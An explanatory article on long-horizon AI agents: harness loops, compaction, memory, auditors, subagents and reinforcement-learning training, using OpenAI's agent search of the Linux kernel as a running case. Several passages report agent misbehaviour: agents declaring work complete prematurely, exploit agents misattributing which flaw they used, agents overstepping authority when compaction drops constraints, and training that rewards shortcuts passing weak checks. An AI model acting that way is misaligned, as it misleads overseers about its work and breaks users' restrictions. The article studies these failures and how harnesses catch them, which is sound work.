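# Long-horizon AI agents: how they work, how far they get, and the case of software vulnerability search

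## What a long-horizon agent is

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that pursues one goal through a long series of steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier steps. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Used alone, the model replies to a person's request and then stops. An agent adds software that runs commands and opens files on the model's behalf, then feeds the results back to it. The model's next reply leads to another action, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

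The search for security flaws in software shows the contrast, because people have done it both with plain model calls and with agents. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as reading another user's files. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about when someone finds it. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes finding a zero-day in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system with plain calls to OpenAI's o3 model and no tools. Heelan chose the code and checked the answer, and the model could only read what he supplied and respond. In October 2026, OpenAI used a large group of agents to search the same kernel. These agents chose the code, looked for flaws, tried to trigger them, wrote working attacks and drafted repairs, according to Help Net Security's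 *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

The difficulty of a long task isn't visible in any single step. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper that proposes control software for long-horizon agents, attributes it to the need to keep a long sequence of interdependent actions on course. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers, gives the example of a model that can solve a research-level problem in one pass but loses track of an earlier decision, or declares a half-finished repair complete, a few hours into a programming job.

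### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's programming agent Codex works, and most agents follow the same pattern. Suppose someone asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The harness, the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder and what the agent may do there, and finally the request itself.

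The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The model can then use the README's contents to choose its next action. Each such cycle is a step, and the full record of the steps in a run is its trajectory. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, and control returns to the user.

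The loop therefore ends when the model sends a message, which it may do too early. Addy Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026) lists declaring "task complete" prematurely as a standard failure of such systems. The other weak point is the growing prompt. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, which can fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Harnesses respond with compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

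Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task from the size of a context window and from memory. Length is a property of the task, and the context window is a property of the model. Memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available at a later one. An agent with a small context window can work through a long task if its harness summarises the work as it goes. A chatbot that recalls a user's preferences from week to week has long-term memory, but may never be given a long task.

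Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. It calls a system a "workflow" if programmers set the sequence of model calls in advance. Systems often combine the two. For example, OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel had fixed stages and used agents within them.

### Searching software for vulnerabilities

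Daroc Alden (2026), in *A flood of useful security reports*, traces the idea of using language models for this work to a 2024 study by Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers. The study found that models could identify real problems in small benchmark exercises but needed a lot of guidance. The work follows a fairly stable order regardless of who does it, and Help Net Security describes the steps in the October run as follows.

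1. Choosing what to inspect. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. A first group of agents picked out the parts that matter for security and that a user with few privileges can reach, which left about 7% of the code.
2. Finding candidate flaws. A second group went through that code and listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. An older technique for this stage is fuzzing, which means feeding a program generated inputs until it fails.
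3. Reproducing them. Further agents tried to trigger each bug inside isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724 of them in 30 hours. An input or program that shows a vulnerability to be real is a proof of concept.
4. Judging severity. Agents tried to turn the most promising bugs into exploits, programs that use a flaw to gain something. Here the prize was root access, which is full control of the machine.
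5. Patching. Agents wrote a repair for each underlying flaw, and human researchers reviewed it.
6. Reporting. OpenAI sent reports and patches to the kernel's maintainers. A flaw that becomes public commonly receives a CVE number, which identifies its entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The "CVE-2025-37899" in Heelan's title is one.

Security researchers call the sorting in the middle of this list triage. They separate real candidates from false ones, set duplicates aside and decide what is urgent. The third stage matters more for agents than it did for fuzzing, because a crash found by fuzzing comes with the input that caused it, but an agent that reads code produces a suspicion that someone has to test.

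Each stage also inherits the mistakes of the one before. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as the defining problem of long tasks, because the state and consequences of every decision carry forward. In an early run of OpenAI's system, for example, the exploit-writing agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of the exploits had reached root through a different zero-day from the one assigned. Anyone who matched those exploits to the assigned bugs would have fixed the wrong code and believed that the vulnerability was closed.

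### Four senses of "long"

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which tests agents on tasks of increasing length, argues that no single definition of a long horizon works across domains, because domains differ in scale and in how agents fail. Even within one domain, "horizon" can refer to at least four quantities.

Human time is how long a task takes a skilled person, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. The best-known measure of AI agents based on human time comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%.

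Running time is how long the agent works by the clock. It often differs greatly from the time a person would need for the same work. OpenAI's *Patch the planet* reports that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits set up a laboratory for automated security testing in less than a day with the help of the model GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. The firm estimates that building it by hand would ordinarily take at least several weeks. This is a project partner's estimate, not a timed comparison, but its direction fits METR's observation that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Running time can also be longer than the time a person would need. A monitoring agent may stay on duty around the clock for a month, while each alert it handles would take a person a few minutes.

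The third quantity is the number of steps. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, and treat it as a property of the task, regardless of who attempts it. But the number of steps taken depends on who does the task. METR reports that agents take fewer actions than people, because they can often write code in one go and need to look up less. So an agent may need only a few steps for programming that would take a person several hours. But it may need a separate step for every field when it fills in a long web form by clicking, even if a person would finish the form in ten minutes.

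The last measure is delay, the time between an action and the evidence that it was right or wrong. The delay is about a second for a misspelt command and decades for some programming errors. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's programming agent to find a kernel flaw of that age. Anthropic says the oldest flaw its Mythos Preview model had found was 27 years old, in the operating system OpenBSD. Writing a few faulty lines may take no more than an afternoon, so the task is short by human time, running time and number of steps, even though the evidence of the mistake took decades to appear. People made those particular mistakes, but an agent's code can also contain errors that go unnoticed for years, because the agent can only repair what shows up in a tool's output while its loop is still running.

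### One long task and many short runs

An OpenAI employee gave Codex an empty project folder and a written specification for a design tool. According to OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, the agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption, processed about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and produced about 30,000 lines of code. For each milestone, it planned, edited code, ran tests and fixed what had failed. The employee chose a design tool because its parts depend on each other, so it breaks quickly if the architecture is wrong. This one run shows that a single agent can sustain a long task, but not how often such runs succeed. The account comes from the company that sells Codex, and the employee says the result is neither perfect nor ready for production.

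Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that searches code for vulnerabilities, scanned more than a million commits (recorded changes to code) in its first 30 days of testing, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI says Codex Security found 11,000 high-impact bugs in a month* (2026). Although 30 days is longer than 25 hours, it measures only how long the service was running, since the scan of one company's code hardly depends on the scan of another's.

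METR considers a thousand separate one-hour math problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A task of many hours, in METR's sense, is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

By that standard, OpenAI's search of the kernel was mostly parallel work rather than one long task. The scan and manual analysis took ten days in all, but the agents could examine 2,308 candidates side by side. The chain of dependent steps runs from a single suspicion to a tested patch and is much shorter than the whole project. Working in parallel also led the agents to duplicate work. They wrote 1,169 working root exploits, which OpenAI reduced to 948 distinct flaws by grouping those with the same cause.

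A third case, between these two, is a project carried out over many short sessions. Osmani, borrowing a comparison from Anthropic, likens it to a team of engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The simplest remedy he describes is a short script that programmers call the Ralph loop. It picks the next unfinished item from a task list, builds a prompt from that item and the stored notes, calls the agent, runs the tests, adds what happened to the notes, updates the list and starts again. The files provide the continuity between sessions. Anthropic reports a similar arrangement, in which one agent broke a specification into a task list and a coding agent then built the features one at a time, leaving written material for the next session. The project as a whole is one long task, but no single run has to stay on course for long, so success depends heavily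 on what the notes contain.

A claim that an agent "worked for a month" can refer to three different achievements, and only the first requires the agent to sustain one continuous line of work for that long.

### What weeks and months would add

A task that takes months differs from one that takes hours in more than the amount of work. Most of what people do over months requires collaboration, whereas all the tasks in METR's test suite are self-contained, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the limits of its method. According to the note, a three-year time horizon could mean that an agent can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the entire job alone. Results from the suite can't show which, because none of its tasks involve back-and-forth between the agent and a person.

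The world outside the task changes over weeks. By the time OpenAI finished its ten days of scanning and analysis, the kernel's developers had already patched 61 of the flaws, and people were reporting and discussing 299 in public. A list that was accurate on the first day was partly out of date by the tenth, and an agent that relies on its first reading of a situation will do work that nobody needs any more. The situation can also change while an agent waits. Osmani describes agents that stop to ask a person for approval and resume hours later, when things are slightly different from what they had recorded.

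Feedback also comes later. Clubic's *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux* reports that some of OpenAI's early patches risked slowing the kernel down or missed other variants of the same flaw. A patch with either fault can still block the original exploit, so it would pass the most obvious test. Reviewers caught these faults, but without review, the evidence might have come months later, as a complaint about a slow server or a second attack. Feedback on business tasks is slow from the start. One of the uses Google proposes for its agent platform is a sales campaign that takes a week to play out, and the first day gives little sign of whether the first message was good.

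An agent also needs a record of why it made earlier decisions. For the 25-hour run, the agent kept a file of its choices and the reasons for them, and its plan included notes on decisions to stop it from going back and forth between alternatives. Such records matter more over a year. An odd-looking line of code may be there to avoid a failure that nobody has seen since spring, and an agent that finds the line in a later session without the explanation could easily remove it. The goal can also lose meaning over time. Osmani describes how a system summarises the original instruction, later summarises the summary, and loses some of the meaning each time.

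Other people are perhaps the hardest part to build into a test. At the last stage of vulnerability search, maintainers have to read a report, believe it and accept the patch. Kernel maintainers have complained of a stream of often vague or unreliable AI-assisted reports. According to Clubic, Google suspended part of its reward programme for flaws in open-source software in October 2026 because it was receiving so many invalid automated submissions. Accurate reports also take time to read. OpenAI followed the Linux community's suggestion to send the most serious flaws first. When it published its account in early November, after several hundred reports and patches, it was still arranging with partners to send the rest.

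## Planning, memory and checking during a long run

The agent loop is enough for a short job, but on a long one the agent also needs a plan, a way to keep information that no longer fits in its context window, and checks on the work so far. The harness supplies most of this. A small invented task shows how the parts depend on each other.

Suppose a sports club keeps its membership list in a small program. Someone asks an agent to record when each membership expires and to add a command that lists members due to renew. At the end of the request, they add that the agent must not change the format of the member file, because the treasurer's spreadsheet reads it.

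The agent looks through the code and writes a plan to store the expiry dates in a separate file, load them when the program starts, add the command and update the instructions. It writes the code for the first two items and runs the program's tests. One fails because a membership that began on 29 February has no matching date in the following year. The agent corrects the calculation, runs the tests again and ticks off both items in a progress file. By now, code listings and test output take up most of the context window, so the harness has the model summarize the work so far. The summary includes the purpose of the job, the fact that the dates load correctly and the command as the next item, but it omits the restriction.

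The harness then opens a new context window containing the summary, and the agent continues. It finds combining two files awkward, so it moves the dates into a new column of the member file and deletes the separate file. This would be a sensible simplification if the treasurer's spreadsheet didn't also read the member file. All the tests pass because they cover only the program, and the agent reports that it has finished. When the treasurer next opens the spreadsheet, it shows expiry dates in place of payments.

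The agent's progress survived the change of context window because it was also on disk. The restriction existed only in the conversation.

### Dividing the goal

An agent plans by using the request and whatever it has learnt about its surroundings to draw up a list of smaller goals. A useful plan also includes a test for each goal. In the 25-hour Codex run, OpenAI describes a plan with milestones small enough to finish in one pass of the loop, each with commands to check whether it was complete. A separate specification listed the goals, the hard constraints and what the project should not attempt, so that the agent would not "build something impressive but wrong".

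A plan can fail because it contains a step the agent can't carry out, or because it rests on an assumption that a later result shows to be wrong. In their survey, Chen and colleagues group planning methods by how early the agent commits to a plan. Some agents write a complete plan and follow it, while others plan one step, look at the result and plan the next. A smaller group searches among several continuations, which takes the most computing. They argue that committing early works in predictable environments but fails in uncertain ones.

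There is less evidence for that rule than its plausibility suggests. One experiment in the survey compared the two main approaches on tasks that required calling data tools. Agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that replanned at every step, and used between a third and half as many tokens. But the tasks were well defined, and according to the survey, nobody has yet cleanly tested how the best approach changes with uncertainty. For the club's program, it would probably be enough to write a full plan and revise it when necessary, for example if the agent found another part of the program that writes the member file.

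Dividing a task into finer steps isn't always better either. Chen and colleagues report that elaborate decomposition can give the agent guidance for a step that doesn't match what it needs when it gets there.

### What compaction loses

For compaction, most harnesses have the working model write a summary, then start a new context with it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90–95% of the context window. But *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking such summaries, describes systems that compact well before the window is full, because models become less accurate as their context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information.

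Salle and colleagues compared five compaction methods in one harness, OpenCode, so that the rest of the agent stayed the same. The tasks were reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small models. None of the four alternatives beat plain summaries: clearing old tool outputs, saving a full copy of the record to disk, deleting the model's earlier reasoning, or having a cheaper model write the summary. How often compaction happened hardly mattered for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting and at most about twice at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive, scoring about 0.60 on reproducing papers when compaction was rare and 0.38 when it was frequent.

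Salle and colleagues also found that summaries left out rules, even though these scores suggest that compaction is fairly harmless. The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules against cheating, which banned copying the original program, using the internet, and building on or wrapping the original. On average, one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries lost instructions like the club's restriction, which cover how to work and what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

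The two findings are consistent. In a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), the goal is fixed and the work is in files, so the agent can recover most of what a summary drops by rereading its output. But if the summary drops a user's instruction that was never in a file, the agent can't recover it. A good benchmark score after many compactions is therefore weak evidence that the agent still follows the user's instructions.

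Telling a model to preserve rules does not reliably make it do so. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to keep safety rules while compressing, but the summary retained only 53% of them after one round and 10% by the fifth. The harm seems to come from leaving out the rules rather than from shortening the text. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their authority 87% of the time when the compacted text omitted the constraints, but never when it kept them.

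One remedy is to copy the original request word for word into every new context instead of compacting it. Salle and colleagues mention an earlier study that did this with both of its methods, so its agents could not lose the rules. This would have been enough for the club's program. But it doesn't cover a restriction the user adds halfway through the work, which the agent would have to write to a file when the user gives it.

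### Notes, retrieval and evidence

A notes file fails if the agent leaves something out, lets the notes go out of date, or never opens the file. Saving everything solves only the first problem, because the agent still has to know when to consult the record. When Salle and colleagues' harness stored the full record on disk and gave the agent its location, scores on reproducing papers stayed about the same for the two newer models and fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

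With larger memory stores, the harness searches for entries that resemble the current question and adds them to the prompt. This works well for finding a fact, but less well for working out where a task stands. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later decisions depend on earlier ones. Agents had to buy a set of products that went together. One agent's memory system retrieved only the second product. Another's retrieved notes from the search for the fourth product, but not the item the agent had finally bought. Both agents missed that the fourth product contained gold and chose a unicorn-themed item that didn't go with it.

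On these shopping tasks, every retrieval and memory system that Chen, Lai and colleagues tested did 12.7 to 22 percentage points worse than keeping the whole history in the prompt. On mathematical proofs, where a step depends on a few clearly stated earlier results, the systems did about as well as the full history or slightly better. In their survey, Chen and colleagues report that retrieval becomes less reliable as more irrelevant sessions are stored alongside the useful one, long before the store is full.

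*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent's record of its progress from the exact details it may need later. The agent maintains a very short record of what it has done, what remains and what comes next. Exact details, such as account numbers, stay in an archive of the original observations, and a small trained model selects which ones the agent should see at each step. In one example, the agent has to pay seven coworkers. It looks up their accounts at step 9, and the model shows them to the agent again at step 33, after the agent has topped up the balance. Depending on the benchmark, between 31% and 49% of the selected details were at least ten steps old.

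The short record seems to matter more than the method of selecting details. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several applications, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 79.8% to 66.1% when Li and colleagues removed the record, but only to 76.2% when they replaced the trained selector with a rule that kept the most recent details. A longer record brought no clear benefit.

*ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores memory as a tree of vectors instead of text. The vectors are long lists of numbers that stand for stages of earlier work. At each step, a small trained controller follows the branch that best matches the current situation and converts it into extra input for the language model, which stays unchanged. The controller also decides whether to add a node or update an old one. At the end of a task, it removes nodes that contributed little and merges those that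 are nearly the same. Removing the tree lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate on simulated household tasks from 95.6% to 83.3%. The drawback is that a person can't read the vectors and correct them, as they could with a notes file.

### Task state that changes only after a check

A progress file depends on the judgement of whoever ticks the boxes. If an agent wrongly marks an item as complete, every later session starts from that mistake. *LongHorizon-Harness* therefore takes this judgement away from the agent that does the work. Each round has three roles, usually filled by the same model in separate contexts:

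- The manager holds the task state and can't touch the computer. It sets one subtask, with conditions for success.
- The executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context and reports what it did. The harness then discards the rest of its record.
- The auditor inspects the resulting files, screens or programs with read-only tools. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning.

The manager then updates the task state from the audit. The state lists requirements, outputs such as files, and facts about the environment, each marked as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager can't change a mark based on the executor's own claim. If the auditor alters any of the work, the harness records a violation and the manager can't use that audit to mark anything as completed.

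In the club's case, "member file keeps its format" would be a requirement, and an auditor could check it by comparing the file with the original. All three roles also receive the original request in every round, so none of them depends on a summary for the restriction.

Two test cases show how the harness helps. In the first, an ordinary Claude Code agent kept returning for more than 400 steps to an unresponsive dialog box in a network analysis program. Under LongHorizon-Harness, the task state recorded that this approach had failed and which evidence was still missing, so later executors went straight to that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The second task was to standardise a document's headings through the word processor's own controls. The ordinary agent edited the underlying file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. With the harness, the agent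 used the controls, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings, and the score was 0.89.

The auditor used 19% to 38% of all tokens, depending on the benchmark. If the manager misreads the request, the auditor may check the work against the wrong conditions. Even when an audit detects a wrong answer, it can't supply a skill the model lacks, which may be why several kinds of short analytical task improved little or got worse.

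### Verifiers and going back

An auditor is one kind of verifier, which is any test, program, second model or person that checks whether a result is correct. A verifier compares a result with some standard and returns a verdict, preferably with a reason. It can pass bad work, as the club's tests did, or reject good work and send the agent off to repair something that wasn't broken. It helps if the verdict is based on something outside the model. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, models that review their own reasoning without outside evidence don't reliably improve it.

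How a check reports failure also matters. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares combinations of models and harnesses, found that models start almost all repairs themselves. The outcome often depends on whether the harness returns the failure as feedback the model can use. When a date test fails, for example, the test's name, the expected date and the actual date are more useful to an agent than "Test failed".

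Sometimes the agent finds a mistake only after it has built more work on top of it. Correcting the latest step is then not enough, and the agent has to return to a point before the mistake. The MAGE system of Chen, Lai and colleagues organises memory for this purpose. It stores a run as a tree and uses four operations:

1. Grow adds each action and its result to the current branch.
2. Compress replaces the steps of a finished subgoal with a summary.
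3. Maintain has a model compare the new summary and the steps behind it with the task, before later work relies on them.
4. Revise returns to an earlier boundary if the check fails, and starts a new branch from there, with a note on what went wrong.

The agent sees the summaries on its current branch, the most recent steps in full, and brief hints from abandoned branches. Failed steps are on another branch, so they don't get mixed up with valid ones the way they can in a searchable store.

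The researchers tested the system with one operation removed at a time. On the shopping tasks, the full system succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 35.3% without Revise, 32.7% without Maintain and 32.0% without Compress. On the travel-planning tasks, Revise accounted for only about 1.2% of steps, and the agent corrected about 67% of the errors after going back. The remaining errors came mostly from weak reasoning or the difficulty of the task, which no memory system can fix.

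The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness inspects the environment itself. Maintain only compares the summary with the recorded steps, so it can only catch an error that left some trace in the record. Returning to an earlier point in memory also doesn't undo what the agent did in the world. Programmers can restore old versions of files, so the club could get its member file back with one command, but it couldn't take back an email sent to all the members.

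### Subagents

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one part of the work. It receives a brief, works in its own context window and returns a report. This keeps the details out of the parent's context, and several subagents can work at once. But the brief and the report are both summaries, so they can lose a restriction, as compaction can. For example, a subagent that writes the club's new command may change the member file if the brief doesn't say to leave it alone.

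In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this and other components by adding them to a very simple harness. In each of the 200 tasks, an agent had to rebuild a program from scratch. Each subagent started with an empty history and a restricted set of tools, and could not start subagents of its own. The parent agent kept control of the budget and the final submission.

Subagents with general roles, such as requirements analysis, architecture design or code generation, could make results worse. Subagents that studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new version's, or reviewed the submission brought some of the most consistent improvements, as did structured tools for reading and editing files. These task-specific subagents may have helped more because a comparison with the original gives the parent agent new evidence, while an architecture document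 gives it more text to reconcile with its own plan. Compaction could also make results worse in these tests.

Some jobs are easier to divide among agents than others. Unlike the candidate flaws in OpenAI's kernel search, the items in the club's plan all involve the same few files, so a second agent would mostly interfere with the first one's work.

### Gains with the same model

Each result in the table compares a system with a baseline built on the same model or models, so a better model can't explain the difference.

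| System | Test | Baseline | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongHorizon-Harness* | WeaveBench: 114 tasks that combine the command line with graphical programs | 51.8% (Qwen 3.7-Plus in Claude Code) | 80.7% |
| *LongHorizon-Harness* | Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line tasks | 69.7% (Qwen 3.7-Plus in Claude Code) | 77.2% |
| MAGE (Chen, Lai and colleagues) | MemoryArena, web search | 48.4% (Qwen3.6-27B with full history) | 56.6% |
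| MAGE (Chen, Lai and colleagues) | MemoryArena, group travel planning | 5.2% (Qwen3.6-27B with full history) | 15.2% |
| CarryOn (Li and colleagues) | Average over three benchmarks and three models | 62.4% (full history) | 75.7% |
| ActiveMem (Wu and colleagues) | ALFWorld: simulated household tasks | 90.6% (Qwen3-8B with MemGen, a rival memory system) | 95.6% |

Methods tested with the same model can still use different resources. LongHorizon-Harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as its baseline on WeaveBench, so some of its gain there may come from extra attempts. On Terminal-Bench, however, it beat the baseline with 24% fewer tokens. MAGE used 55% fewer tokens on average than keeping the full history. CarryOn and ActiveMem also had the advantage of a component trained beforehand. Li and colleagues trained a separate selector for each benchmark on successful runs from its official training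 tasks, and they note that the selector may not carry over to new environments. SWE-Pruner, the best other method of managing context, is a fairer comparison for CarryOn than the full history, and CarryOn beat it by 6.7 points.

Some of the differences also amount to only a few tasks. Li and colleagues ran each setting once, and one of their benchmarks has only 40 tasks. On that benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 5, an older compression method beat CarryOn by 80% to 75%, a difference of two tasks.

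Other published gains reflect several changes at once. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work, LongHorizon-Harness raised the number of tasks Qwen 3.7-Plus completed from 3 to 9 out of 108. The baseline was an official run in a mode that allowed a single action at a time, whereas the new system could switch between screen control and the command line. The same mismatch affects the result for Claude Opus 4.7 on a smaller set of OSWorld tasks. Its completed tasks rose from 7 to 12, which the paper reports as 20.0% to 34.3% in one place and 20.6% to 35.3% in another.

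Most of the tests in the ActiveMem paper are short, including school mathematics and trivia questions. The test closest to long work combines sixteen questions into one task. On this task, ActiveMem scored 2.83 for exact answers, against 0.57 for the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B, but the comparison is between different models. The paper reports that ActiveMem needed 27.1% of the larger model's peak tokens, though its table implies about 30%. The 27.1% figure matches the table's row for a rival system.

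Each system's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and the tasks are long only by benchmark standards. The longer MemoryArena tasks take roughly 80 to 240 steps, and the median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours. None of the tests shows whether an audited task state stays accurate for a month.

### Harness or model?

Results like these have led some researchers to conclude that the harness matters more than the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defends this view for long tasks and frontier models of comparable strength, and argues that leaderboards credit models with gains that come from the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* offers some support, since which model did better on Terminal-Bench depended on the harness. Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands harness but lost in the three others, in one case by 30 points.

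By contrast, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that the harness had little effect on a model's best result. It ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on long AI research tasks in three settings: Claude Code for all of them, each developer's own harness, and OpenCode. Each model's best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between settings, and the ranking of the models never changed. The harness mainly affected how consistent the attempts were.

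Much of this disagreement seems to come from what each side compares. If researchers compare models of nearly equal strength, the choice of model can explain only a little of the variation in results, so the harness looks decisive. The harness explains little when they compare three mature programming harnesses with similar features. Where both vary widely, their effects can be similar. Hu and colleagues looked at the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. With the model fixed, the best and worst harnesses were 19.4 points apart, and with the harness fixed, the Claude models spanned 22.8 points. In a small test of 17 game-related tasks, Qwen 3.7-Plus with LongHorizon-Harness outscored Claude Opus 4.7 in plain Claude Code, by 0.733 to 0.680, but Opus with LongHorizon-Harness reached 0.809. Chen and colleagues, whose survey tends to give the harness more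 credit, still list how to divide credit between model and harness as an open measurement problem.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an optimised harness can raise the share of problems an agent solves at the first attempt but leave it less able to solve harder problems than it was with the original harness.

A harness's advantage usually shrinks when a stronger model replaces the old one. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead of the elaborate OpenHands harness over a minimal one fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with a stronger model. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long inputs, using each model's best harness instead of answering directly raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 0% to 38.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 60% to 68%.

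Part of this difference arises because a strong model has less room to improve. On the 17 game-related tasks, LongHorizon-Harness raised Qwen's score by 0.209 and Opus's by 0.129. As a share of the points each model had been missing, the gains were almost equal, at 44% and 40%. On LongHarness Bench, a clear gap remains even by this measure, since the best harness removed 38.5% of Qwen's failures and 20% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

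How much a harness helps also depends on the type of task. Hu and colleagues tested ten models and found that elaborate harnesses mainly made up for weak models on software repairs, where the procedure is fairly fixed. On open-ended work, such as building a whole program, stronger models could benefit more because only they could reliably use the harness's extra features. On the game-related tasks, LongHorizon-Harness tripled Qwen's token use but cut that of Opus, the stronger model, by a third, probably because Opus needed fewer rounds of correction.

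Sometimes a harness makes a strong model perform much worse. On one LongHarness Bench task, which asks for pairs of equivalent programs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% by answering directly and 0% inside OpenCode. A team that upgrades its model therefore can't assume the old harness still helps, and would have to test the new model with parts of the harness switched off.

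## How models are trained for long tasks

Besides building a harness around a model, developers can train the model itself on long tasks, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning works best where a score is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained agents to use websites and scored them only on whether they completed the task. For other tasks, the scorer can run a program's tests to judge a software repair, or check whether a proof of concept triggers a security flaw.

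### From scores to a changed model

In one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the attempts with each other. The number that drives the update is called the advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model attempts the sports club's task eight times, and one attempt passes. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempt and slightly less likely to write what it wrote in the others. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores.

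The model learns whatever the check rewards. In the club's case, all the tests passed even though the agent had broken the treasurer's spreadsheet, so training on those tests would have made the same mistake more likely. Meng (2026) notes in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* that agents trained this way still learn shortcuts that satisfy the final check. Weak checks are common even in well-known test sets. Chen and colleagues cite a manual inspection of successful repairs on SWE-bench, in which 31% had passed only because the tests were too weak.

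### What length does to the signal

In the basic method, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the club's tests had included the spreadsheet, the attempt would have failed, and training would have discouraged both the correct fix for 29 February and the change to the member file. The credit assignment problem is working out which steps deserve credit or blame for the result. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, point out that a failed attempt may contain many correct steps.

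Much of this evens out over enough attempts, because good steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But a longer task has more good and bad steps to tell apart, and the same money buys fewer attempts.

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) updated a small model 150 times, using 16 tasks with eight attempts each for every update, or 19,200 attempts in total. If each attempt took ten minutes, the total running time would be 3,200 hours. The table shows what those hours would yield for attempts of two lengths, assuming that an hour costs the same either way and that the untrained model succeeds 1% of the time.

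| | Ten-minute attempts | Ten-hour attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored attempts | 19,200 | 320 |
| Groups of eight | 2,400 | 40 |
| Updates | 150 | 2.5 |
| Groups with at least one success | about 185 | about 3 |

Three useful groups are far too few to train on, and 1% is probably generous for the longer task. Using more computers would shorten the wait but not reduce the total cost. With 128 attempts running at once, the attempts for all 150 updates would take 25 hours for the shorter task and about two months for the longer one. *WebGym* (2026), which trained agents to use websites, reports that its training curves converged after about 24,000 attempts. At ten hours each, that many attempts would take 27 years of total running time.

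Long attempts also vary more in duration. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *CompactionRL* that GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. If training continues while it waits, the finished attempts come from an increasingly outdated version of the model. In their method, the model attempts each task once, and a second model, the critic, learns to predict how well an attempt will end from any point in it. An attempt that ends better than the critic predicted has a positive advantage, so the method doesn't need a group for comparison.

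The model GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% on a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks when trained with the critic-based method, and 61.8% with a group-based method. The critic doesn't explain the whole difference. When the researchers stopped correcting for the unequal lengths of different parts of an attempt, the score fell to 60.0%, below the group-based method. *GraphHCA* (2026) describes training a critic at the scale of a language model as costly, and as particularly difficult when scores are sparse.

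### Getting the first successes

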